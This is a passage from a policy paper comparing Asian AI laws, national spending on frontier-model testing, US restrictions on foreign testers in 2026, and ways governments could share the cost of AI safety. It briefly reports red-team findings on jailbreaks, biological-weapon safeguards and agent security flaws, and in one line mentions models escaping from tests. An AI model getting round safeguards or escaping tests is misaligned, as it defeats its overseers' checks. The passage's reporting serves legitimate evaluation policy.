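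South Korea shared the worry that British ministers give as a reason not to legislate, but it passed a mild law anyway. The International Trade Administration still calls the Korean market attractive to American firms. Korea's example weakens the British claim that a single country can't pass such a law, although Korea has yet to show that it can enforce one.

### Japan's promotion law

Japan passed its AI law in May 2025. Its title describes it as an act to promote the research, development and use of AI, and Park classes it as soft law that works through guidance and cooperation rather than penalties. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI policies. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise or guide the companies involved, but it can't fine them under the act. Foreign companies have the same mild duties as Japanese ones.

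Japan's main contribution to frontier AI governance is the Hiroshima AI Process, an international initiative it launched as G7 chair in 2023. The process produced voluntary principles for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. BAKOM describes a 2022 Japanese strategy under which the state offers non-binding guidance and lets the private sector regulate itself. Japanese ministers have since said they want the country to be the easiest in the world in which to develop and use AI.

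Japan's preference for guidance is older than the EU's duties on general-purpose models, which weren't in the Commission's original 2021 proposal. But in February 2024, a working group of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a much stricter law. It would have let the government designate developers of very capable models and require them to test for dangers, with penalties for non-compliance. Japan's 2025 AI law contains none of these provisions.

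Japan offers the best evidence of free-riding in Asia, because a plan for frontier rules there shrank just as the EU's became law. The evidence isn't strong, though. The plan came from a party group and never became government policy. In the same period, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's frontier bill and President Trump revoked Biden's order on safety reports, so a wish to keep in step with the United States would also explain the change.

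*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of 30 July 2026, Japan addressed every area of AI governance the study examined, from risk assessment to incident reporting, without any binding rules. When people used Grok to make sexualised images in January 2026, the government asked the social network X to improve its safeguards but could not order it to do so under its AI law.

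Japan is willing to follow the EU in some areas of regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls its privacy law the closest in the region to the GDPR, and Japan and the EU each recognise the other's data protection as adequate, which lets personal data flow between them more easily. Copying the AI Act would bring Japanese developers no similar benefit, because those that sell models in the EU have to comply with the Act whatever Japanese law requires.

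### Singapore's voluntary tools

Singapore has no general AI law. It published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and added versions for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. It also offers AI Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to test their systems against a set of principles. The frameworks and the toolkit are voluntary for both foreign and local developers.

Voluntary frameworks can be specific. Schwab and colleagues found six provisions for assessing, before a model's release, whether it could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Five were in EU documents, and the sixth was in Singapore's voluntary AI Verify framework of 2025.

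In June 2023 an official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency behind AI Verify, told CNBC that the country was not looking at regulating AI for the time being and first wanted to learn how people used it. The national strategy of that December, which Park quotes, promised measures tailored to the risks of each use, because an AI that improves a video game calls for less caution than one that helps to choose job candidates.

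*Navigating AI Policy Landscapes* (2025), a comparison of AI policies across several regions, links Singapore's voluntary approach to its role as an international business hub and its wish to lead in AI governance. This is partly regulatory competition, since a city that depends on international business has good reason to offer companies guidance rather than fine them. It is also plausible that Singapore is waiting to learn more before it regulates, though after seven years of frameworks this explains less than it did in 2019.

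Singapore would have the strongest incentive of the three to free-ride. If the EU's value of protection is set at 100 and others are scaled by population, Singapore's is about 1.3, so the two-government formula predicts that Singapore will spend nothing once the spillover, s, reaches 0.013. Yet it has spent years developing tools that anyone can download, so saving money was not its only aim. It may have wanted influence.

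### Taiwan, Vietnam and India

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It sets principles for the government, such as safety, transparency and privacy, and tells ministries to develop rules for their own fields, but it puts no specific duties on frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues describe a Taiwanese framework from the same year that gives sectoral authorities a standing task of classifying AI risks in 15 areas, including help with weapons of mass destruction. The framework is soft law and doesn't require developers, local or foreign, to act on the risks the authorities identify.

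Vietnam has gone further with an AI law passed on 10 December 2025 and in force since 1 March 2026. Its binding rules depend on risk and also apply to foreign companies doing AI business there. Park groups it with laws that, like the EU's, apply one set of rules across all sectors. The main duties depend on how a system is used rather than how capable the underlying model is, so a frontier developer comes under them mostly through the products it offers in Vietnam. Officials presented the law as a way to manage risks while encouraging innovation. A common criticism of following the EU may apply to Vietnam. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a review of AI policy in poorer regions, reports concerns that EU-style rules fit badly in countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them.

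India has decided against an AI law for now. Its technology ministry concluded in guidelines of November 2025, which Park quotes, that existing laws, such as those on data and consumer protection, can deal with the risks it could see so far. The ministry prefers to regulate uses rather than the technology itself, so frontier developers have no special duties, wherever they are based. It moved much faster on fake media, and in February 2026 it required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video.

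### Six governments compared

| Government | Main instrument | Binding duties on frontier developers | Foreign firms | Officials' main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, respond to accidents, report results | Covered, and larger ones need a representative | Growth, with a foundation for trust |
| Japan | AI promotion act, 2025 | Only general cooperation with the government | Covered, without fines | Making AI easy to develop and use |
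| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks since 2019 | None | Free to take part | Learning first, then rules suited to each use |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | None specific to them | No special duties | Promoting AI while protecting rights |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force March 2026 | Mainly through risky uses of their models | Covered | Managing risks while encouraging innovation |
| India | Governance guidelines, November 2025 | None | Existing laws only | Existing laws are enough for now |

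None of the officials' reasons above is that EU law already protects people in Asia. The closest thing to an official argument for aligning with the EU came from South Korea's National Human Rights Commission, which largely supported the civil society groups that wanted an EU-style law. (As with Britain and Switzerland, silence about the EU is only weak evidence against free-riding.)

Free-riding does not explain the differences, because if it did, the smallest economies would do the least. Vietnam, the smallest economy of the six, passed a binding law, while Japan and India, the two largest, have no specific duties for frontier developers.

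The size of a country's AI industry also does little to explain whether it legislated. South Korea ranked third in the world for notable models in 2025 and so had more to lose from strict rules than the others, yet it passed a law. Its industry may explain how it wrote that law. The threshold is above every Korean model, so the government could regulate frontier AI without burdening any Korean developer.

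Trade is also a poor predictor of how strictly a country regulates AI. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam all export more goods to the United States than to the EU, but only Japan chose a law with hardly any duties. Fear of annoying Washington can explain why South Korea's fines are small, but not why South Korea has an AI law and India doesn't.

Legal tradition best explains which of these governments passed an AI statute. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam have civil-law systems, which rely heavily on written codes, and all four passed one. Singapore and India inherited English common law, which leaves more to the courts, and neither did. But legal tradition can't explain why Vietnam's statute binds companies while Taiwan's mostly addresses the government.

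Six countries are too few to prove much. If four of the six had passed statutes at random, there would have been a 1 in 15 chance that they were exactly the four civil-law countries. But other explanations could also have matched by luck. If four explanations each pick out a different group of four countries, the chance that one of them fits perfectly by luck is 4 in 15, or about 27 per cent. The governments also watch one another, so they aren't six independent cases. Korean lawmakers, for example, wanted to be among the first to pass an AI law.

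### Where Asian governments do least

Comparing different duties within each country is more useful, because free-riders should do least where the EU's rules protect them most. Schwab and colleagues provide the best data for this. Between June and July 2026, five researchers reviewed official texts from 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Taiwan and India. They looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

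A survey of 20 jurisdictions found 101 relevant documents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions covered at least three of the subjects surveyed, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding duty on developers to test their models. South Korea requires developers to assess risks, which a company could do largely on paper. Bans were nearly four times as likely to concern what people do with AI as what a system is able to do.

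Governments in the region have concentrated on regulating how AI is used and have mostly not regulated the models themselves, which is roughly what one would expect if they were free-riding on EU regulation. When a company retrains a model to satisfy the EU's AI Office, people in Seoul and Singapore probably benefit too, but EU rules on how an employer may use AI do nothing for a job applicant in Osaka.

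But two other explanations fit the same pattern. Governments may lack power over foreign developers, as in Britain and Switzerland. Or many regulators may simply be applying existing laws to the companies they already supervise, since Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the public bodies responsible had mandates older than general-purpose AI. The evidence is also limited because the paper is a working draft, leaves out defence and national security, and counts rules without measuring enforcement.

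South Korea's choice of duties fits free-riding better than its decision to legislate does. The ministry can fine a company directly for not telling Koreans that they are dealing with AI. That duty is divisible, and Korea can't rely on EU enforcement to secure it at home. For model safety, where the spillover is probably largest, Korea set a threshold ten times the EU's and can't fine a company until it disobeys an order.

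Korea has also secured its own copy of the company's safety results and a local representative to question about them, neither of which the AI Act provides to people outside the EU. This would be a sensible way to rely on a larger regulator, which can press the company for a safer model while Korea stays informed. The officials' explanations don't suggest that they planned it that way, and Park's account of a ministry in a hurry to extend its powers makes it unlikely. If the ministry starts checking those results itself once the grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest, Korea will be doing work that a free-rider would leave to the AI Office.

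## Who pays for testing frontier models, and who benefits

The Korean ministry can check a developer's safety results only if it has staff who can test a model and access to one. Few governments have both. Britain pays for much more testing than the size of its economy would suggest, and other countries get much of the benefit free. But twice in 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from the newest American models, and the second time it targeted the British testers.

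### From access to a published result

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The work has five steps:

1. The institute gets access to the model. An ordinary account shows what a customer can do with it, but the testers need a version without safeguards to see what the model is capable of.
2. Specialists design the test. They might write questions about laboratory work that no textbook answers, and put the same questions to trained biologists for comparison.
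3. The institute runs the test, preferably many times, since a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt.
4. The testers tell the developer what they found. The developer can then retrain the model, add a filter or delay the release.
5. The institute publishes some of the results and holds back whatever would help an attacker.

The third step can be expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's advice that nobody should interpret a model's cyber risk without knowing how much computing power the testers used. A model that fails a hacking task on a small computing budget may complete it on a large one. A poorly funded institute may therefore tell its government that a dangerous model is safe.

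When the UK's AI Security Institute tests a frontier model, other countries can use three products of the work without paying: the published report, any test software the institute gives away, and the repaired model, if the developer repairs it for everyone. They don't get the institute's access to the model, its unpublished findings or its experience of running the test. Some allies get more than the public does. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute's findings also inform its dealings with national security partners and international counterparts.

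Britain decides who sees its test results, so they become a public good only when it publishes them. Until then, they are closer to what economists call a club good, which is available only to members.

### What seven governments spend

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its parent ministry, DSIT, has set aside £240 million for it over the four years from 2026–27, or £60 million a year, according to the ministry's annual report. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. If that money covers the same four years, the institute will have about £90 million a year.

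Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Figures in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, suggest that this is roughly 0.5% of what Congress gave the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

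The table gives each body's latest figures and their dates. It also shows yearly spending per million of GDP, in local currency, to adjust for the size of each economy.

| Body | Money | Per million of GDP | People | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (2026) | 22 | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | Tests models by agreement with developers, researches risks |
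| United States: CAISSI | $10 million a year (2026) | 0.3 | No permanent director (November 2026) | Tests models by agreement, supports American AI |
| EU: AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up (2024) | 2.5, once only | Over 125 in the whole office (2025) | Enforces the AI Act, can demand access |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years (2024) | 3 | Government and university researchers | Carries out and funds research |
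| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Part of a larger agency's budget | – | About 30 (2025) | Develops test methods and guidance |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Part of a research institute's budget | – | About 30 planned (2024) | Researches and tests for the government |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for its host centre (2022) | 13, if spread over five years | University researchers | Develops test methods, researches risks |

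As a share of its economy, Britain spends about 70 times as much as the United States, which would need a budget of nearly $700 million to match that share. Japan's economy is about as large as Britain's, but its institute had fewer than a third as many people as Britain's.

Some of these comparisons are rough. Singapore's money also pays for research on privacy and other kinds of digital trust, and most of the AI Office's staff do something other than testing. The office also pays for some outside expertise, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help evaluating dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American figure excludes other agencies that test models, such as the Energy Department's nuclear specialists, who have worked with Anthropic. Britain would remain far ahead of the others even after accounting for these differences.

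The American government has proposed raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, partly to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to test leading Chinese models (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). But the first purpose Gates and Szakal list is to speed up American innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI. The five priorities NIST (2026) had listed for the centre that March all concerned the adoption, security or competitive position of American AI. People in other countries may benefit from this work, although that isn't its purpose.

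Switzerland has no public institute for testing frontier models. Its two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, have the skills to set one up, and together they released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025. If the Swiss government spent the same share of GDP on testing as the British government does, it would pay about 19 million francs a year.

### The case for one strong tester

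Finding dangers is close to a best-shot good, so one strong institute might be enough for everyone. Britain's record gives that argument some support. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the country's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's tests had identified a large number.

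OpenAI published an unusually specific account of this work in September 2025. British testers had looked for ways around the safeguards that keep its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. They sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports, and it changed its systems in response. Somebody using ChatGPT in Seoul or Zurich got the same improvements as somebody in London, at the British taxpayer's expense. (So did OpenAI, which received expert security testing from a foreign government.)

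A count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many were serious, or how many the developer would soon have found itself. The British government also has an interest in praising its own institute. Still, developers have kept sending models to the institute although no law required it, which suggests that they find the results useful.

Other governments benefit more clearly from Inspect, the institute's software for building and running evaluations. It has been free for anyone to use since May 2024. It handles the functions that most tests need, such as sending tasks to a model, letting the model use tools in a sealed-off computer and scoring what it does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. A new institute can therefore spend its first year writing tests instead of software, and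 rerun tests that other institutes wrote.

Qualified testers are also scarce. Someone who understands both virology and machine learning can work for only one institute at a time, and seven governments competing for that person mostly raise the salary. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the AI Security Institute's testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body. Splitting it into seven teams of 15 would probably make the world's testing worse.

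### What a second tester adds

The same OpenAI account contains a good argument for having more than one tester. The American centre also examined ChatGPT Agent, and found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British team had been working on biological safeguards, so the second tester helped by examining a different kind of risk.

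Repeating the same test has its uses as well, as governments learned when they tried it together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the EU and nine countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. (It has since dropped "safety" from its name.)

For the network's first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it made things up about a text it was given. Small differences in how the teams ran the tests changed the scores. That is worrying for any government that plans to rely on a single score from another country, since the score may partly reflect choices the testers hardly thought about.

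In the second exercise, whose results were published in June 2025, teams from the member institutes gave more than 6,000 prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The models' safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. The teams also found that when another AI model did the scoring, people who spoke the language had to check it.

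In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. One group tested whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud, and another tested their hacking skills. Results depended on settings such as the number of attempts an agent was allowed. The testers also had to read the record of what an agent did, because a pass or fail result alone might not show why it passed or failed.

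These exercises are good evidence that repetition and local knowledge are useful, but only modest evidence that seven full-scale institutes are needed. The first two used models that anyone can download, and the participants learned mostly about how to test. They revealed no new danger in an unreleased frontier model. A small team of native speakers with borrowed software could do much of what the language exercise required.

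Each country also has its own infrastructure. If the British institute showed that a model can break into a typical company network, Korean officials still would not know whether it could break into a Korean hospital's. To find out, they would need a practice copy of that hospital's system, and they may have good reasons not to send its plans abroad.

A government that relies on a neighbour's tests still has to interpret the results. In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal coined the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to use outside knowledge. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows, which comes partly from doing its own research. The same is probably true of ministries. An official who has never run an evaluation will struggle to tell whether "no evidence of uplift" means that the model is harmless or that testing stopped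 early for lack of money.

The last reason for having several testers is political. The American centre used to publish its findings, but the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. Officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior members of the centre's staff to the White House. Defenders of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Either way, a country that had closed its own institute because the American one published everything would now have neither its own institute nor published American findings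 to rely on.

### June: the models disappear

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the letter ordered the company to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The official grounds were national security and a disagreement about a flaw that could let users get around the model's safeguards.

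Anthropic could not easily comply by cutting off only foreigners, so it suspended both models for everyone three days after launching Fable 5. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

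The June order was arguably less serious for testing than it looked, because people abroad couldn't use the models either and so had less need of a test for the time being. But they were still exposed to anything an attacker with access might do, and under the letter's wording, British and Japanese government testers counted as foreign nationals like any others.

### September: the testers lose access

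The second restriction applied directly to testing. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June.

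A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. "Because they're American companies", the official explained, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The reason is a respectable one, because if a model can find unknown vulnerabilities in software, a government will want to use it on its own networks before others have it. The same reason would apply equally to every other foreign institute, however friendly or competent.

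Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, saying that only some American organisations could use it and that the company was working with the government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The White House relented in October. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's 11 October report, said that American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld models before the first report, so the interruption was probably longer.

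### How open is safety knowledge?

The events of 2026 show two ways a government can stop knowledge of a model's dangers from spreading abroad. It can keep foreign testers away from the model, and it can withhold its own testers' results. For a few weeks in the autumn the United States was doing both, since its agencies were to test first and its testing centre had stopped publishing. The usual argument about free-riding on tests depends on such knowledge being hard to contain, so that once somebody knows a model is dangerous, everyone else can find out.

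For a country that depends on other governments' tests, the spillover, s, is therefore lower than it looked in 2025 and harder to predict. Everyone who uses a repaired model still benefits, but a warning about an unrepaired one may now reach only the US government.

In the two-government formula, a country responds to a lower s by spending more itself. This assumes that money buys protection, which is only partly true in testing. If Canada had tripled its institute's budget in September, the White House could still have withheld the same models. More spending would help with work that doesn't need early access, such as testing models already on sale, but it wouldn't reverse the refusal. A fall in s may therefore give a government more reason to act while leaving it fewer useful ways to do so.

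The EU is better placed in one respect, because the AI Office's power to evaluate models rests on published law, whereas the US government uses a classified threshold to determine which models it sees first. But RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Its power to evaluate is also clearest for models already on the EU market, so it is a poor substitute for early access.

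### Who built more afterwards

In July, the Commons science committee cited the restrictions on both companies as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that partners could cut off access on a whim.

Most of the money has gone into acquiring models and computers rather than testing models. Britain has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million programme for domestic AI companies. A group of British firms, including the defence company BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The European Commission proposed a package on technological sovereignty. In South Korea, the vice-chairman of the presidential AI council cited the June controls as a reason to keep building Korean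 AI. Some of these plans were already under way before 12 June, so the controls can't have caused them, though they may have strengthened them.

A national model gives a country a fallback. It doesn't help anyone find out what an American model can do, and most people will keep using the American model if it is better.

The extra £120 million for the British institute looks like the exception. The government announced it on 23 October, less than two weeks after the Telegraph's report, along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats. But ministers cited cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats to justify the money, and the announcement followed months of news about models escaping from tests. The dispute over access may have helped the institute's case within government, but there is no public evidence that it did.

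Japan's plans predate both restrictions. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said she wanted to double the staff of its institute and eventually reach about 200, about the size of Britain's. Australia announced an institute in November 2025, a year after joining the network. No government is known to have expanded its testing because of what happened in June or September, though budgets take longer than that to change.

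### Are the low spenders free-riding?

The United States is the oddest case. It spends the least on testing, as a share of GDP, of the countries with a separate figure, and its people benefit from British tests of the models they use, but it doesn't act as if it is content to leave the work to Britain. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. In September the United States insisted on going first. Its centre's small budget seems to reflect the low, though now rising, priority of testing more than a decision to free-ride, and its access to the models costs it almost nothing because the companies are American.

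Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all spend some money and took part in the network's tests. Because they contribute in kind, they aren't free-riding under the strict definition. The timing also suggests that governments aren't free-riding. Most of those in the table founded an institute after 2023, which few would have done if Britain's had made others unnecessary.

The same facts can be read less flatteringly. If institutes share their unpublished findings mainly with each other, a government needs its own institute to see them. A team of 30 people may then be enough to give a country access to far more than the team could discover itself. This would explain why there are so many small institutes beside one large one. Each country would still be contributing something, though, and Singapore, which helped to lead the work on languages, has clearly contributed more than the minimum.

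None of these governments openly relies on another's tests in the way medicines regulators rely on each other's assessments. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, has a list of regulators it trusts, but Canada and Japan have nothing similar setting out when they will treat a British AI test as their own, or what they will do if the test is not run.

Lack of access explains why a small institute can't examine an American model a month before launch, but not why it would fail to test at all. Once the model is on sale, anyone can buy an ordinary account and test it. Anyone can also download the best open models, remove their safeguards and test them without asking a company or the White House. On hacking tasks, these open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

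That leaves Switzerland as the most likely free-rider on testing. Its people benefit from repairs that British testers prompt, and its universities could do the work, but it contributes no institute, staff or money. There is no sign, however, that Swiss ministers planned to test models and stopped because Britain was doing it. They may never have thought of testing as their job, which would make the benefit a windfall. Switzerland is also the most exposed. When the White House asked developers to hold back their models, Britain noticed at once and had a team with three years of results to support its case. Switzerland had no testers, so it would have learned of the gap from press reports.

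## Ways to share the cost of AI safety between governments

Governments might share the cost of AI safety in five ways. The simplest is to help pay for someone else's testing, which Switzerland could do even though it has no team that tests frontier models. Governments could also formally recognise each other's tests, pass laws that take effect only once other countries act, form a club, or sign a treaty. Which of these would help depends on why a government is doing so little. For example, if a minister is afraid of losing access to American models, an invitation to help fund testing in the EU would not address that fear.

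### Paying the supplier

The most direct way to stop free-riding is for governments that benefit from another government's safety work to help pay for it. A large regulator does too little when nobody abroad pays for the benefit they get, so payment also gives it a reason to do more.

Non-EU states already help to fund several EU agencies. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland contribute to the aviation safety agency, EASA, and sit on its management board without a vote. Switzerland also contributes to Frontex, the border agency, because it belongs to the Schengen area of passport-free travel. That contribution was set to rise from 24 million francs in 2021 to an estimated 61 million by 2027. Opponents forced a referendum in May 2022, and 71.5 per cent of voters backed the increase.

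Voters had a strong reason to pay, though, because Switzerland could have lost its place in Schengen if they refused. The EU can't exclude the Swiss from the benefits of a retrained model in the same way. A Swiss government would probably want something for its money that the EU can withhold, such as access to the incident reports that companies send to the AI Office.

The sums would be small. If Switzerland had contributed in proportion to its GDP, its share of the money the EU set aside to establish the AI Office would have been a little over €2 million.

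Payments between governments, whatever their size, need to be conditional on extra safety work. In the two-government example with one large and one small country, if the small country gives 0.9 units unconditionally, the large regulator keeps the money and still stops at 100. If the small country pays the 0.9 only when the regulator raises its spending to 111.1, both end up slightly better off.

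Governments have begun to share the cost of safety research. In July 2025 the Canadian AI Safety Institute joined companies and charities in backing the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund led by its British counterpart for work on keeping AI systems under control. Ho and colleagues describe a much larger "AI Safety Project" modelled partly on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states pay according to national income. They worry that it might struggle to get access to the best models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them.

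The main objection to paying a regulator is that the payer gets no vote. EASA's non-EU members have accepted this, but they do have seats on its management board. The Swiss government currently has neither a vote nor a seat in EU regulation of frontier AI. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no management board that other governments could join, so a contributor would need a separate agreement. A testing institute without legal powers would be easier to support because it can't impose anything on the countries that fund it. For example, sending five virologists to an institute in London for two years would raise few questions of sovereignty.

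### Recognising another country's tests

Formal recognition of others' test results suits a government that lacks testers, or that could hire them but would only repeat a better team's work. The government states whose results it accepts, for which risks and under what conditions, and keeps the power to refuse them. Medicines regulators already work this way.

In aviation, the EU and the United States accept much of each other's work when they certify aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, it emerged that the American regulator had left much of the original safety assessment to Boeing. The EU's regulator, EASA, grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the Americans did. It then reviewed the design itself and let the aircraft fly again in Europe two months after the Americans had cleared it. Mutual recognition had let a serious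 mistake spread, but EASA still had the engineers and the legal power to stop relying on the American regulator.

Canada might accept British tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon. It could require that the testers had a version without safeguards, that the model on sale in Canada is the one they tested, and that Canadian officials can read the whole report. Canada would still test for itself whether the safeguards work in Inuktitut. It would also need to decide what to do if it rejects a model. Without a frontier AI law, it could at least warn hospitals about the model and tell public bodies not to buy it.

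A government can recognise another's testing method and report without needing a certificate. This matters because there is currently no approval to recognise. The AI Office doesn't certify models before release, and the British institute reports its findings rather than giving a pass or a fail. Scores also depend on how the testers set up the test, so governments can begin with one risk on which the institutes already agree about how to test.

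The agreement should also cover what happens if the test doesn't take place. When the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, a country relying on that institute would have needed to know whether to wait, test the models itself after release, or do nothing.

### Laws that wait for other countries

If a government holds back because it is afraid of regulating alone, its parliament can pass a law now that takes effect only when enough other countries have passed similar laws.

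In 2013, Connecticut passed a law on labelling genetically modified food that would take effect only if other states acted too. Four other states, including one bordering Connecticut, had to pass similar laws, and the north-eastern states with such laws had to have more than 20 million people between them. These conditions were never met. Vermont, with about 600,000 people, passed a labelling law without such conditions in 2014. Before it took effect, Campbell Soup and General Mills announced that they would label their products nationwide. Congress replaced the state laws with a federal standard in 2016.

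Connecticut's conditional law protected its food companies from having to move first but had no other effect. Vermont, a much smaller state, got some of the largest firms in the industry to change their labels, because separate labels for one state were a nuisance. EU rules on training may affect Switzerland for the same reason. Vermont's example also suggests that a small jurisdiction can sometimes act by itself.

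The theory behind conditional laws is still sound. With two equal neighbours, a government that promised to spend 100 was 11 units worse off if the other broke its promise. If neither law takes effect until both have passed, neither government takes that risk by passing its own. A government also has no reason to stay out, because doing so would stop its neighbour's law too, and both would lose the 7 units they would have gained. This works only while every participant is needed. If ten countries might join and five are enough, a sixth can leave the work to the others. A conditional law also doesn't prevent a government from repealing it later.

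A minister can also abuse a condition that delays a law until other countries act, by setting it so high that it will never be met. But the threshold is public, so it reveals more than a speech does. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, says that no single country can require independent tests before release. Parliament could pass a milder duty, to assess severe risks, that would start once three large economies had one. The EU and South Korea already do, so the British law would make three and start immediately. If Reynolds objected that the United States had to be one of the three, the public would at least know which country he was waiting for.

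### A club with a common market

Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Switzerland are medium-sized countries, each too weak to regulate frontier AI developers alone, but they could do so together. They have about 320 million people between them, compared with 450 million in the EU. A developer might be willing to leave Switzerland, but it would be much more reluctant to leave all six.

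Governments could form a club whose members would share test results, including unpublished ones, and agree on terms for selling frontier models. Members might also bar their public services from buying a model unless its developer has let the club's testers examine it. Non-members would not see the full results, so a government would have to contribute to benefit from them.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty behind its standards. Its members inspect each other, and it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, whose banks and businesses then face more checks abroad. Ho and colleagues name the task force as one model for a body that would set AI safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The network of AI safety institutes has tested models jointly but has no policy on market access.

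During a panel at India's 2026 AI summit, Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, called AI governance fragmented and argued that middle powers should pool their resources, according to Digital Watch's account of the panel, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

Secrecy is a drawback of a club. A warning that a model can help attack water systems can be copied for free, but if only members hear it, people in a non-member country such as Kenya are no safer. The club should therefore publish its warnings, but let only members see the detailed reports and choose what to test.

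A harder problem is that the United States could retaliate by restricting access to American models. Six governments acting together would have no more right to an early version of a model than one government has. They could still insist on testing a model before it goes on sale in their markets, although their customers would sometimes have to wait. It is doubtful that the governments would stay united if their banks needed an unavailable model to fix their software.

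### A treaty with minimum duties

A treaty is the best of the five for weakest-link tasks such as guarding model weights, because it can set a common minimum standard and let inspectors check compliance.

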